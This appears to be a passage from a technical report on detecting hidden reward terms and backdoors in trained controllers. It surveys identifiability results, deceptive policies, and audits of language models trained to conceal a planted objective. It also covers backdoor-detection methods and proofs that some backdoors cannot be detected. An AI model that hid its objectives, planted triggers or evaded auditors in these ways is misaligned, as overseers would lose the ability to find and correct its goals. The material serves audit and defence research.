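Any bonus above 0.03, added to the specified 0.95, satisfies this condition, whether the bonus is 0.031 or 1,000. So does code with no hidden term, if the specification itself sets the reward for holding during maintenance at 0.98 or more. The controller is the same in all these cases, so watching it for longer can't distinguish sabotage from a specification the reviewer hasn't seen.

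If the other rewards are unknown too, many more reward functions fit the policy. For example, a penalty of just over 0.3 for draining with the flag on gives the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward fits any policy, since every action is then optimal. A reward that is positive for each action the controller takes and zero for the others also fits. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal controls reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and observed that they show only that the chosen controls are the best ones.

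The inequalities are more useful for rejecting a reward than for finding one. A reviewer with the specification can check whether the observed policy is the best one under the specified reward. In the flag-on state it isn't, because the policy holds, and holding forever returns 9.5 while draining returns 9.8. So either the reward in training differed from the specification or training fell short of the best policy. The amount of return lost by holding helps to distinguish these explanations. Short training could easily miss the small action gap in the original tank. It would not easily explain a controller that still holds in the version where holding overflows the tank, unless training hardly ever visited that state.

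### Policies that leave some choice to chance

Many training algorithms add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, so that the controller keeps trying every action. The best policy then favors better actions without ruling out the others:

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, λ sets the amount of randomness, and Q and V include the randomness bonus in the return. For such a policy, the ratio of two actions' probabilities in the same state gives the difference between their Q-values, which is more information than an inequality.

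With λ = 0.01 and only one action at normal level, a controller trained on the tank's specified reward drains a high tank about 95% of the time and holds about 5%. With the 0.05 bonus and the flag on, it drains only about twice in a billion steps. Multiplying the logarithm of the hold-to-drain probability ratio by λ gives 0.2, which is how much more holding is worth than draining. A reviewer who can read the probabilities therefore learns the size of the preference as well as its direction.

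The reward is still not determined. Cao and colleagues proved that for a policy of this kind, any function v that assigns a number to each state yields exactly one reward that fits:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′)

If the next state is partly random, v(s′) is averaged over the possible next states. The function v is the value function for that reward, and the policy gives no direct information about it. The table below applies the formula to the tank's altered controller with three choices of v.

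| Level | Flag | Action | Probability | Reward if v is 10, 9.8005 and 10 | Reward if v is 10, 9.8005 and 9.5 | Reward if v is 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | any | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| High | off | drain | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.001 |
| High | off | hold | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.030 |
| High | on | drain | 0.000000002 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.200 |
| High | on | hold | nearly 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |

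(The three values of v are for normal level, high level with the flag off, and high level with the flag on.)

The first reward column is for the code with the 0.05 bonus for holding. The next has no bonus and instead penalizes draining by 0.5, but it produces exactly the same probabilities. The two rewards differ by a potential of 0.5 on the flag-on state. The reward in the last column is a rescaled log-probability, which assumes that the controller never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption.

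The freedom is this large because the tank has five rewards, while the policy gives only two independent numbers, one probability for each of the high-level states. That leaves three free numbers, one per state. In general, a task with n states leaves n free numbers, however many actions there are.

### Two discounts, or two plants

Each action probability depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes next, so separating the two requires a second policy, trained on the same reward with a different discount. Changing the discount changes how much the future counts but not the immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that two such policies determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the actions differ enough in where they lead. No method based on policies could do better, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the controller's behavior.

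The tank meets the condition. At a discount of 0.9, the controller holds when the flag is on under both the bonus code and the penalty code. One extra training run at 0.95 distinguishes the two kinds of code. Under the bonus code, holding forever is worth 20 and draining is worth 19.8, so the controller still holds. Under the penalty code, holding is worth 19 and draining is worth 19.3, so the controller drains.

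Changing the plant's dynamics works in the same way. If the simulator makes the pump fail half the time, the original controller and one trained there on the same reward together determine the tank's rewards up to a constant. But if the pump fails only when the flag is off, we still cannot tell the bonus from the penalty, because nothing has changed in the state where they differ. So we can identify a hidden term only if the variation affects the states that trigger it.

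Runs of fixed length can provide some of this variation by themselves, because the future counts for less as the end approaches and the best action may change. Cao and colleagues showed that for this variation to determine the reward, every other state must at least be reachable from the starting state in the same number of steps. The tank doesn't meet this condition, because a run that starts at normal level never reaches high level.

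The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. It assumes exact probabilities, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in them can become large errors in the reward if the two tasks are too alike. Nobody could estimate a probability of two in a billion by watching the controller, so the reviewer would have to read it from the network's output. A team that can retrain a controller at a new discount usually has the reward code and could read that instead.

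The method makes most sense when a supplier trains controllers to order but won't show the code. The buyer could ask for two versions trained with different discount factors. If no reward fits both, either something other than the discount factor changed between the runs, or at least one run did not reach the best policy.

### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. The table gives the cases that matter for a finished controller.

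| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recorded runs of a policy that takes only optimal actions | As above, and nearly any reward in states that the runs never visit |
| Exact probabilities of an entropy-regularized policy in every state | Potential-based shaping, and how the reward is spread over possible next states if the average stays the same |
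| Recorded runs of an entropy-regularized policy | As above, and any reward on transitions that no run can reach |

Recorded runs provide the least evidence about reward in the states they don't visit, which is where a hidden term is likely to be. They do limit the reward in those states somewhat, because a large enough reward there would draw the controller in. But the tank's controller can't turn the flag on, so a bonus of any size can't be detected from runs where the flag stays off.

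The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants a controller that performs well in the same plant. Any reward that fits the evidence will do, and Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of evidence are good enough for that purpose. It does matter to a reviewer, because the bonus and the penalty lead to the same controller but are different lines of code and may have different authors.

A recovered reward may also fail to predict what a controller would do in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on the next state, evidence from one environment leaves the reward essentially unconstrained wherever a second environment behaves differently. Engineers routinely face this problem when they train in a simulator and deploy on a plant that differs slightly. Skalse and colleagues also caution that their results assume the policy comes from the process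 the observer has in mind. A neural network that stopped training early can violate this assumption because it is neither optimal nor exactly entropy-regularized.

### Reconstructing rewards on small grids

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested how much reward information a policy leaks. Unlike a reviewer, the owner of a controller may want to keep its reward secret, for instance because it contains people's personal preferences. One common protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that a small change in the rewards barely changes the odds of any particular result. A number called the privacy budget sets the noise level, and a smaller budget means more noise.

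Prakash and colleagues used 24 grid worlds based on FrozenLake, a game in which the controller crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. Half of the worlds had 25 squares and the rest had 100. They trained controllers with eight private methods, built on value iteration (which computes the best policy from the known rules), deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization. They tried nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 up to a setting with no noise, and repeated each experiment ten times.

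The observer in this test knows the rules of the grid and the finished policy. A linear program is used to search for a reward under which the policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin, with a preference for small rewards. Prakash and colleagues compared the result with the true reward using three distances between the normalized values, and counted the squares where the two rewards had different signs.

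The error did not depend on the privacy budget and was about as large after the noisiest training as after training with no noise. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making a policy private does not make its reward private. A likely reason is that the linear program uses only the policy's actions, so noise that doesn't change the actions doesn't affect the reconstruction, and nearly all the private controllers earned similar returns whatever the budget.

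It is harder to say how much leaked. The only baseline is a policy trained without noise, so a flat error curve could mean that the reconstruction was equally good at every budget or equally poor. Pictures of four grids suggest something in between. The reconstructed rewards show a bar of obstacles in one grid and blocks of valuable squares in another. In a third, they wrongly mark some dead ends as valuable. In the fourth, the policy keeps to the edges and the reconstruction is poor in the middle, as the theory predicts for places a policy doesn't visit.

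These worlds are tiny, with at most 100 states and four actions, and the observer knows the rules exactly. The method also assumes that the reward depends only on the square the controller occupies, but the tank's bonus depends on the action. A reward of that form for the tank would show only that being at high level with the flag on gives at least as much reward as being at normal level. A reviewer might then look for a bonus on the state, although the code attaches it to an action.

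Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, instead measured whether the recovered reward ranks policies in the same order as the true one. They proved that it does when the observed policy is as random as possible while keeping the return above a set floor, provided the observer has a complete record of the behavior. With only ten recorded runs, the best policy for the recovered reward still earned almost as much as the true best policy, even when the randomized policy itself earned far less.

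This is consistent with the table of what each kind of evidence leaves open, because shaping doesn't change the order of policies. It is also fairly useful to a reviewer of an entropy-regularized controller. In the tank, the recovered reward would rank holding above draining when the flag is on, while the specification ranks draining above holding. The reviewer would see this conflict without knowing which line of code to look for.

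### Policies that mislead an observer

Reconstruction assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption in a simulated network defense with five agents, some real and some decoys. An observer records the agents' behavior, infers their rewards with one of three inverse reinforcement learning methods, and uses those rewards to try to pick out a real agent. The defender wants the observer to pick wrongly.

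The observer's neural-network method found a real agent in at least 99 of 100 trials against ordinary policies, but it chose the decoy in all 100 trials against policies designed to point to that particular decoy. Other policies were designed only to make real agents and decoys look equally important. The method still chose the real agent in about a third of trials against these policies, at the setting that Kim and colleagues highlight. At the settings they highlight for each kind of deception, the policies kept 98.04% to 99.99% of the best possible return.

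The small loss in return is not very surprising, because policies with almost the same return can behave quite differently, and an observer sees only the behavior. If the tank's controller holds for one extra step before draining, it loses 0.3% of its return, but an observer who assumes it acts optimally will infer a different reward.

In this study the owner is protecting the system from an outsider, but someone who plants a hidden term in a controller also controls its training and could mislead observers in the same way. A reconstructed reward that matches the specification is therefore weak evidence if the supplier isn't trusted. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test the deception on observers who expect it, which they leave to future work. Chirra and colleagues, who also trained misleading policies, tried two simple methods for an observer who knows about the deception, and neither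 beat ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Both studies used simulated problems with finite sets of states and actions. Even if the reward stays hidden, anyone who puts the controller in the right state can still observe the conditional behavior.

### Reading a goal from the network

A neural network's internals might reveal more than its actions do. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) probably comes closest to reading a goal from a trained policy. It studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

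Mini and colleagues first predicted whether the policy would reach the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, predictions based on three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. They then looked at a layer halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and 11 of them had high values at the position of the cheese.

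To check that these channels matter, they replaced their values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

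The network's tendency to head for the corner is the more important result for someone looking for a hidden reward. The training reward was for reaching the cheese and had no term for the corner, but the two always went together in training, so the network learned to head for the corner as well. Even a perfect reading of the network would therefore reveal what it had learned, which can differ from what its reward code rewarded. An engineer who found that a policy tends to hold when the flag is on could not tell from that alone whether the reward code had a term for it.

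Mini and colleagues could also see the cheese in the maze and search for channels that matched it, whereas a reviewer looking for an unknown trigger condition does not know what the channels should match.

Networks can also be trained to be easier to read. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, penalized long connections between neurons, and the networks separated into groups that handled movement along different axes. Editing a group's weights confirmed what it did. The policy networks had two layers of 32 neurons and worked on grids of no more than 18 cells, and average returns fell moderately as the penalty grew. The penalty has to be applied during training, so the method can't help with a controller that a supplier has already trained.

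*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Recovering an unknown reward is not one of the categories. The survey counts 34 works that imitate an opaque policy with a readable one, half of them using decision trees. A tree for the tank would contain a rule such as "if the level is high and the flag is on, hold". That rule describes the odd behavior well, but it would be the same whether the cause was a bonus, a penalty or a training run that ended too soon. No published work appears to have recovered an unknown reward from the internals of a control policy.

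### Audits of language models with planted objectives

Researchers have gone further with language models, where they can plant an objective and see whether others find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. (A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings during training.) The model learned this from made-up documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it to hide the objective when asked about it.

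Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Teams 1 and 2 used one to find a feature related to errors in reward models, which led them to the made-up documents. Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model and searched the data, so the training data seems to have mattered more than the weights. The documents were only 0.01% of the 4.5 million text sequences the teams received. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the fastest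 team's use of the autoencoder.

Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that the task may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because a few documents stated the key facts outright. They considered the task possible in principle without the data, and Team 4 came close. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but without the data it couldn't rule out other explanations, such as direct training on each strange habit.

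Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After they trained the model to conceal its objective, automated questioning almost never exposed it. Two indirect prompting methods that had succeeded in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original study also almost never worked. One internal feature was active when the model exploited the errors, but in the original Llama model it was active mainly on technical text such as chemistry. The researchers didn't run a blind game, so we don't know whether an investigator would have noticed this feature.

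A larger test, *AuditBench*, supports the same conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models and hurt with others. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

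The best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs when the training documents described the behavior. It helped much less when the model had learned the behavior from examples alone, and the gain largely disappeared after stronger concealment training. A controller is closer to the model trained on examples, because it learns from numbers and its training contains no text about its reward. The prompting methods that helped in these audits also cannot be used on a controller, because they all rely on the model producing text.

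Access to what the model learned from does carry over. For a controller, the counterparts of the training documents are the reward code, the simulator and the logged rewards. A buyer who can obtain the code and the specification can compare them directly and doesn't need to infer the reward. With only the policy, the buyer is in much the same position as team 4, but can't hold a conversation with the model. The buyer can, however, set the controller's inputs to any state, and the tank controller has only three inputs.

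## Searching a trained policy for conditional behavior

Setting the inputs works well for the tank, because a tester can try all three states and see the controller hold when the flag is on, though the reward behind that choice stays ambiguous. A grid controller that reads hundreds of measurements has too many states to try, so testers mostly run it on ordinary episodes and look at the average result.

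### Why acceptance tests miss it

If a state occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n random episodes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, and about 3 million for a state that occurs once in a million. If an episode is a month of grid operation, as in RL2Grid, 3,000 episodes cover 250 simulated years and 3 million cover 250,000 years.

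A test may reach the state that triggers the behavior and still not detect it. Suppose the tank's acceptance test requires a return of at least 9. The episode with the flag on returns 9.5 instead of 9.8 and passes. Someone watching would see a full tank that doesn't overflow. The robots that Zhang and colleagues trained fell over, which is much easier to notice.

Testers can also set unusual conditions on purpose. With 20 on/off inputs, turning on each one alone takes 20 tests, and turning on every possible set of three takes 1,140. Each test result still has to be compared with a right answer, and automated defenses differ mainly in what they substitute for that answer.

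### Searching for inputs that cause failure

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for inputs, such as an opponent's moves, that an outsider could use to make a trained policy fail. The defender can run the policy in a simulator but can't see its parameters. The method builds a tree of input sequences one step at a time, scores each sequence by how much reward the policy loses, and tries more sequences from the branches where the loss is largest. It then replays the most damaging sequences to check that the failure repeats.

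Chen and colleagues tested this on backdoored policies for races between two robots and for a simulated phone network in which one malicious device sends odd signal measurements. They ran each search 500 times, with up to 1,000 episodes per run. The table shows the percentage of runs that found a working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second policy to provoke failures.

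| Search method | Ant robot | Humanoid robot | Network, responsive backdoor | Network, moderately responsive | Network, barely responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 58.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5 | 60.9 | 94.9 | 48.4 | 12.1 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |

Searches of clean policies found no triggers. Chen and colleagues say that their search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it. If each search succeeds 73.5% of the time, four independent searches would all fail only 0.5% of the time. But the success rate varied a lot between policies, so repeating the search probably helps less with the hardest policies.

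The search would find the tank's fault only if someone had already decided that a full tank was a failure. By default, the search looks for low reward. Under the altered reward code, holding would score 10 and draining 9.8, so the search would avoid the faulty behavior. Under the specified reward, holding forever loses 0.3. For the ant robot, Chen and colleagues accept a trigger only if the loss is an outlier by about four standard deviations. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, as assumed earlier, 0.3 is far too small. They also let testers define failure directly, and for the humanoid they counted any fall as a failure. With a rule such as "the level must not stay high for ten steps", the search would find the tank's fault almost at once.

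A failure also doesn't prove that the reward code has a hidden term. Trained grid controllers can do badly under random attacks alone. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarize a US intelligence research program on backdoors that began in 2019. They found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data. They say these "natural" trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

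### Watching for unusual behavior

*BehaviorGuard* looks for unusual behavior while the controller is running, without using reward. It first records how likely the policy is to take each action in clean runs. During operation, it measures how many standard deviations each action's probability is from its clean average, then sums the squares to get a drift score. A step counts as suspicious if its score is above 95% of the clean scores. After five suspicious steps in a row, the method replaces the policy's action half the time with the action that was most common at that point in the clean runs.

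On four Atari games, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored case had a more than 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. In Breakout, the trigger cut the backdoored policy's average game score from 445 to 33, and the average was 518 with the defense running. The study leaves open whether an attacker could evade the method by training a policy to drift less.

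This method would probably detect that the controller is holding the tank high. When the tank is high, the entropy-regularized controller from the last section holds it there about 5% of the time with the flag off and nearly always with the flag on. Its drift score would therefore be high at every step of holding, unless more than 5% of the steps in the clean runs were also holding steps. But the score would be just as high if the specification called for a full tank during maintenance, because it measures only whether behavior is unusual. The correction might not drain the tank, because the replacement action depends on the time step and not on the state, and by the sixth step of a clean run the tank is at its normal level.

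*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores single steps by how unfamiliar they are. Guo and Huang record 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. The uncertainty is high for state-action pairs far from any in the recorded episodes. The model needs whole episodes, so they complete the current one with endings from recorded episodes.

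The average AUC was 0.856 for triggers added to the image in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves in four two-player games. The AUC stayed about the same when an "if" statement switched the agent to a separate failing policy, although several other defenses did no better than chance. Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps score higher on average, but they assume that those steps are farther from the recorded data than ordinary steps, which is most of what they set out to show.

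These scores come from test sets with equal numbers of clean and backdoored samples, but triggers are rarer in practice. Against the attack from *Adversarial Inception*, the method caught 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean ones. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, only about one in 135 flagged steps would be a triggered one.

PolicyGuard would probably miss the tank's fault. If one episode in 1,000 starts with the flag on, about 20 of the 20,000 recorded episodes will, and the suspect controller holds in every one, so holding during maintenance becomes part of the normal data. If only one episode in a million starts that way, the recordings will probably contain none, and the state will look unfamiliar whether the controller drains or holds. The method also assumes that the recordings come from a clean environment. That works for a patch that an attacker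 adds to an image, but a maintenance flag is part of the clean environment.

### Comparing with a retrained controller

A second controller can supply the correct behavior to compare against. The team rewrites the reward from the specification, as in the earlier code comparison, has someone else review it, and trains a controller on it. It then looks for states in which the two controllers choose different actions. *I Don't Think So* (2021) simulates one agent and compares both agents' choices at every step. Each time they differ, the algorithm records the state, lets the other agent act for a while, then returns to that state and continues with the first. It then swaps the agents' roles and repeats. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) compares where each policy ends up after a fixed number of steps. In the tank example with the flag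 on, one controller leaves the level high and the other returns it to normal.

It still takes about 3,000 ordinary episodes to reach a state that occurs once in 1,000, but the tester no longer has to recognize the fault. The tester can also skip the simulator and give both networks artificial states. At two milliseconds per decision, the speed of one grid controller mentioned earlier, comparing two networks on 3 million states takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some of those states will be physically impossible, so someone has to sort the results.

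In small tasks, two policies can be compared exactly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use a model checker, a program that works through every possibility in a formal model. It maps every state a policy can reach from a starting state, and two policies with the same map behave identically in that environment from that start. For the tank, the check has to start with the level high and the flag on, because the controller never reaches that state from a normal level. Gross and colleagues also found policies that behave identically but rely on their input features to different degrees, so a network's sensitivity to the maintenance flag is weak evidence of a hidden term unless the actions differ too.

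### Disagreements between ordinary training runs

Two controllers trained on the same correct code can also behave differently. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "lottery-like behavior over independent runs" and argues that standard deviations can understate it. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two reward objectives, with three random seeds each, and measured how far behavior depended on the factor under study. The measure ranged from −0.070 to 0.110 under one objective and from 0.063 to 0.110 under the other, so the runs differed by more than the objectives did. Runs on the tank task can easily differ, because draining at once is worth only 0.03 more than holding for one step and then draining, and a policy whose training stops early may not have learned the difference.

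A buyer can establish a baseline by training a group of controllers on the reviewed code with different seeds. Suppose the buyer trains 19, and all of them drain in some state where the supplied controller holds. If the supplied controller were another run of the same code, the chance that it alone would hold would be at most 1 in 20. That is modest evidence for one state, and across 1,000 states chance could produce up to 50 such disagreements on average. Several controllers from the supplier would give stronger evidence. If five of theirs all hold and five retrained ones all drain, the probability of that split by chance is at most 1 in 252.

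It also helps to rank disagreements by how much they reduce the return under the specified reward. In the version of the tank that overflows, holding forever is worth −40 and draining is worth 9.8, a gap too large to attribute to a slightly different training run. In the original tank, the loss is only 0.3, so the disagreement could easily rank low. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that makes independent runs behave alike. Any remaining disagreements would then be more informative, but only if the supplier also used the method.

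Another option is to fix the random seed. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated hovering task five times from one seed and got learning curves that coincided, while five different seeds, with the same hardware and settings, gave widely spread curves. If a supplier's training is fully repeatable, the supplier could rerun it with the reviewed reward code and the original seed. The two runs would stay identical as long as both versions of the code returned the same rewards, but an extra 0.05 at a single step would normally make them diverge. A match would mean that no hidden term had added any reward during training, so the controller couldn't have learned from one. The test may be too sensitive, because a harmless difference in rounding could also make the runs diverge. It may also be unnecessary, because a supplier willing to run it may be willing to show the reward code used in the original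 training.

Every version of this test can miss bad behavior if both controllers train in the same tampered simulator or if the specification itself is wrong, because the controllers can then learn the same behavior and never disagree.

If the test finds a fault, a retrained controller is also the obvious replacement. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely from a trained model without damaging its normal performance. A team that owns the reward code can avoid this problem by deleting the hidden term and retraining.

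### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Their attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. One version works for any classifier, and a client who can only query the backdoored classifier can't find an input where it differs from the clean one. Another version works for a particular way of training simple networks, and even a client with the full network and the training data can't tell that the network has a backdoor.

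These constructions require the trainer to change the model itself or the random numbers that training uses. A hidden reward term does neither, since it affects the controller only through the rewards. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a similar restriction, in which the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on examples. Training on those examples produces a model that recognizes new triggers, so a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. For the same reason, an attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient learner.

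Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule about a list of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position in the list, the attacker's model recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy with 10,000 trigger examples, and a defender's model reached 85% to 93%. For rules that mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and defender's models stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had largely memorized their training examples.

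Rewards play much the same role as labels, and Kaneko extends the argument to language models trained through a reward model on poisoned human preferences. Extending it to reward code for controllers is only an analogy, because the proof assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution, whereas a controller's actions affect which states it encounters. Still, a reward term seems unlikely to teach a controller a condition that a defender couldn't learn from the same logged steps. But the defender needs those steps, and Kaneko names getting representative examples as the one remaining barrier. A buyer who has only the policy therefore faces the sampling problem again.

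The impossibility results apply to a buyer who receives only the trained model, not to a reviewer who can read the condition in the reward code. The buyer can't assume that a dishonest supplier used the reward to create the conditional behavior, since the supplier could have edited the network directly. The proofs are for classifiers, but they are a good reason not to treat a test that finds nothing as a guarantee.

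Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove cryptographically that training ran as agreed, with the client supplying the random numbers. For a controller, the proof would also have to cover the simulator and the reward code. It could show that training used a particular reward file, but someone would still have to read the file to find the tank's extra branch.
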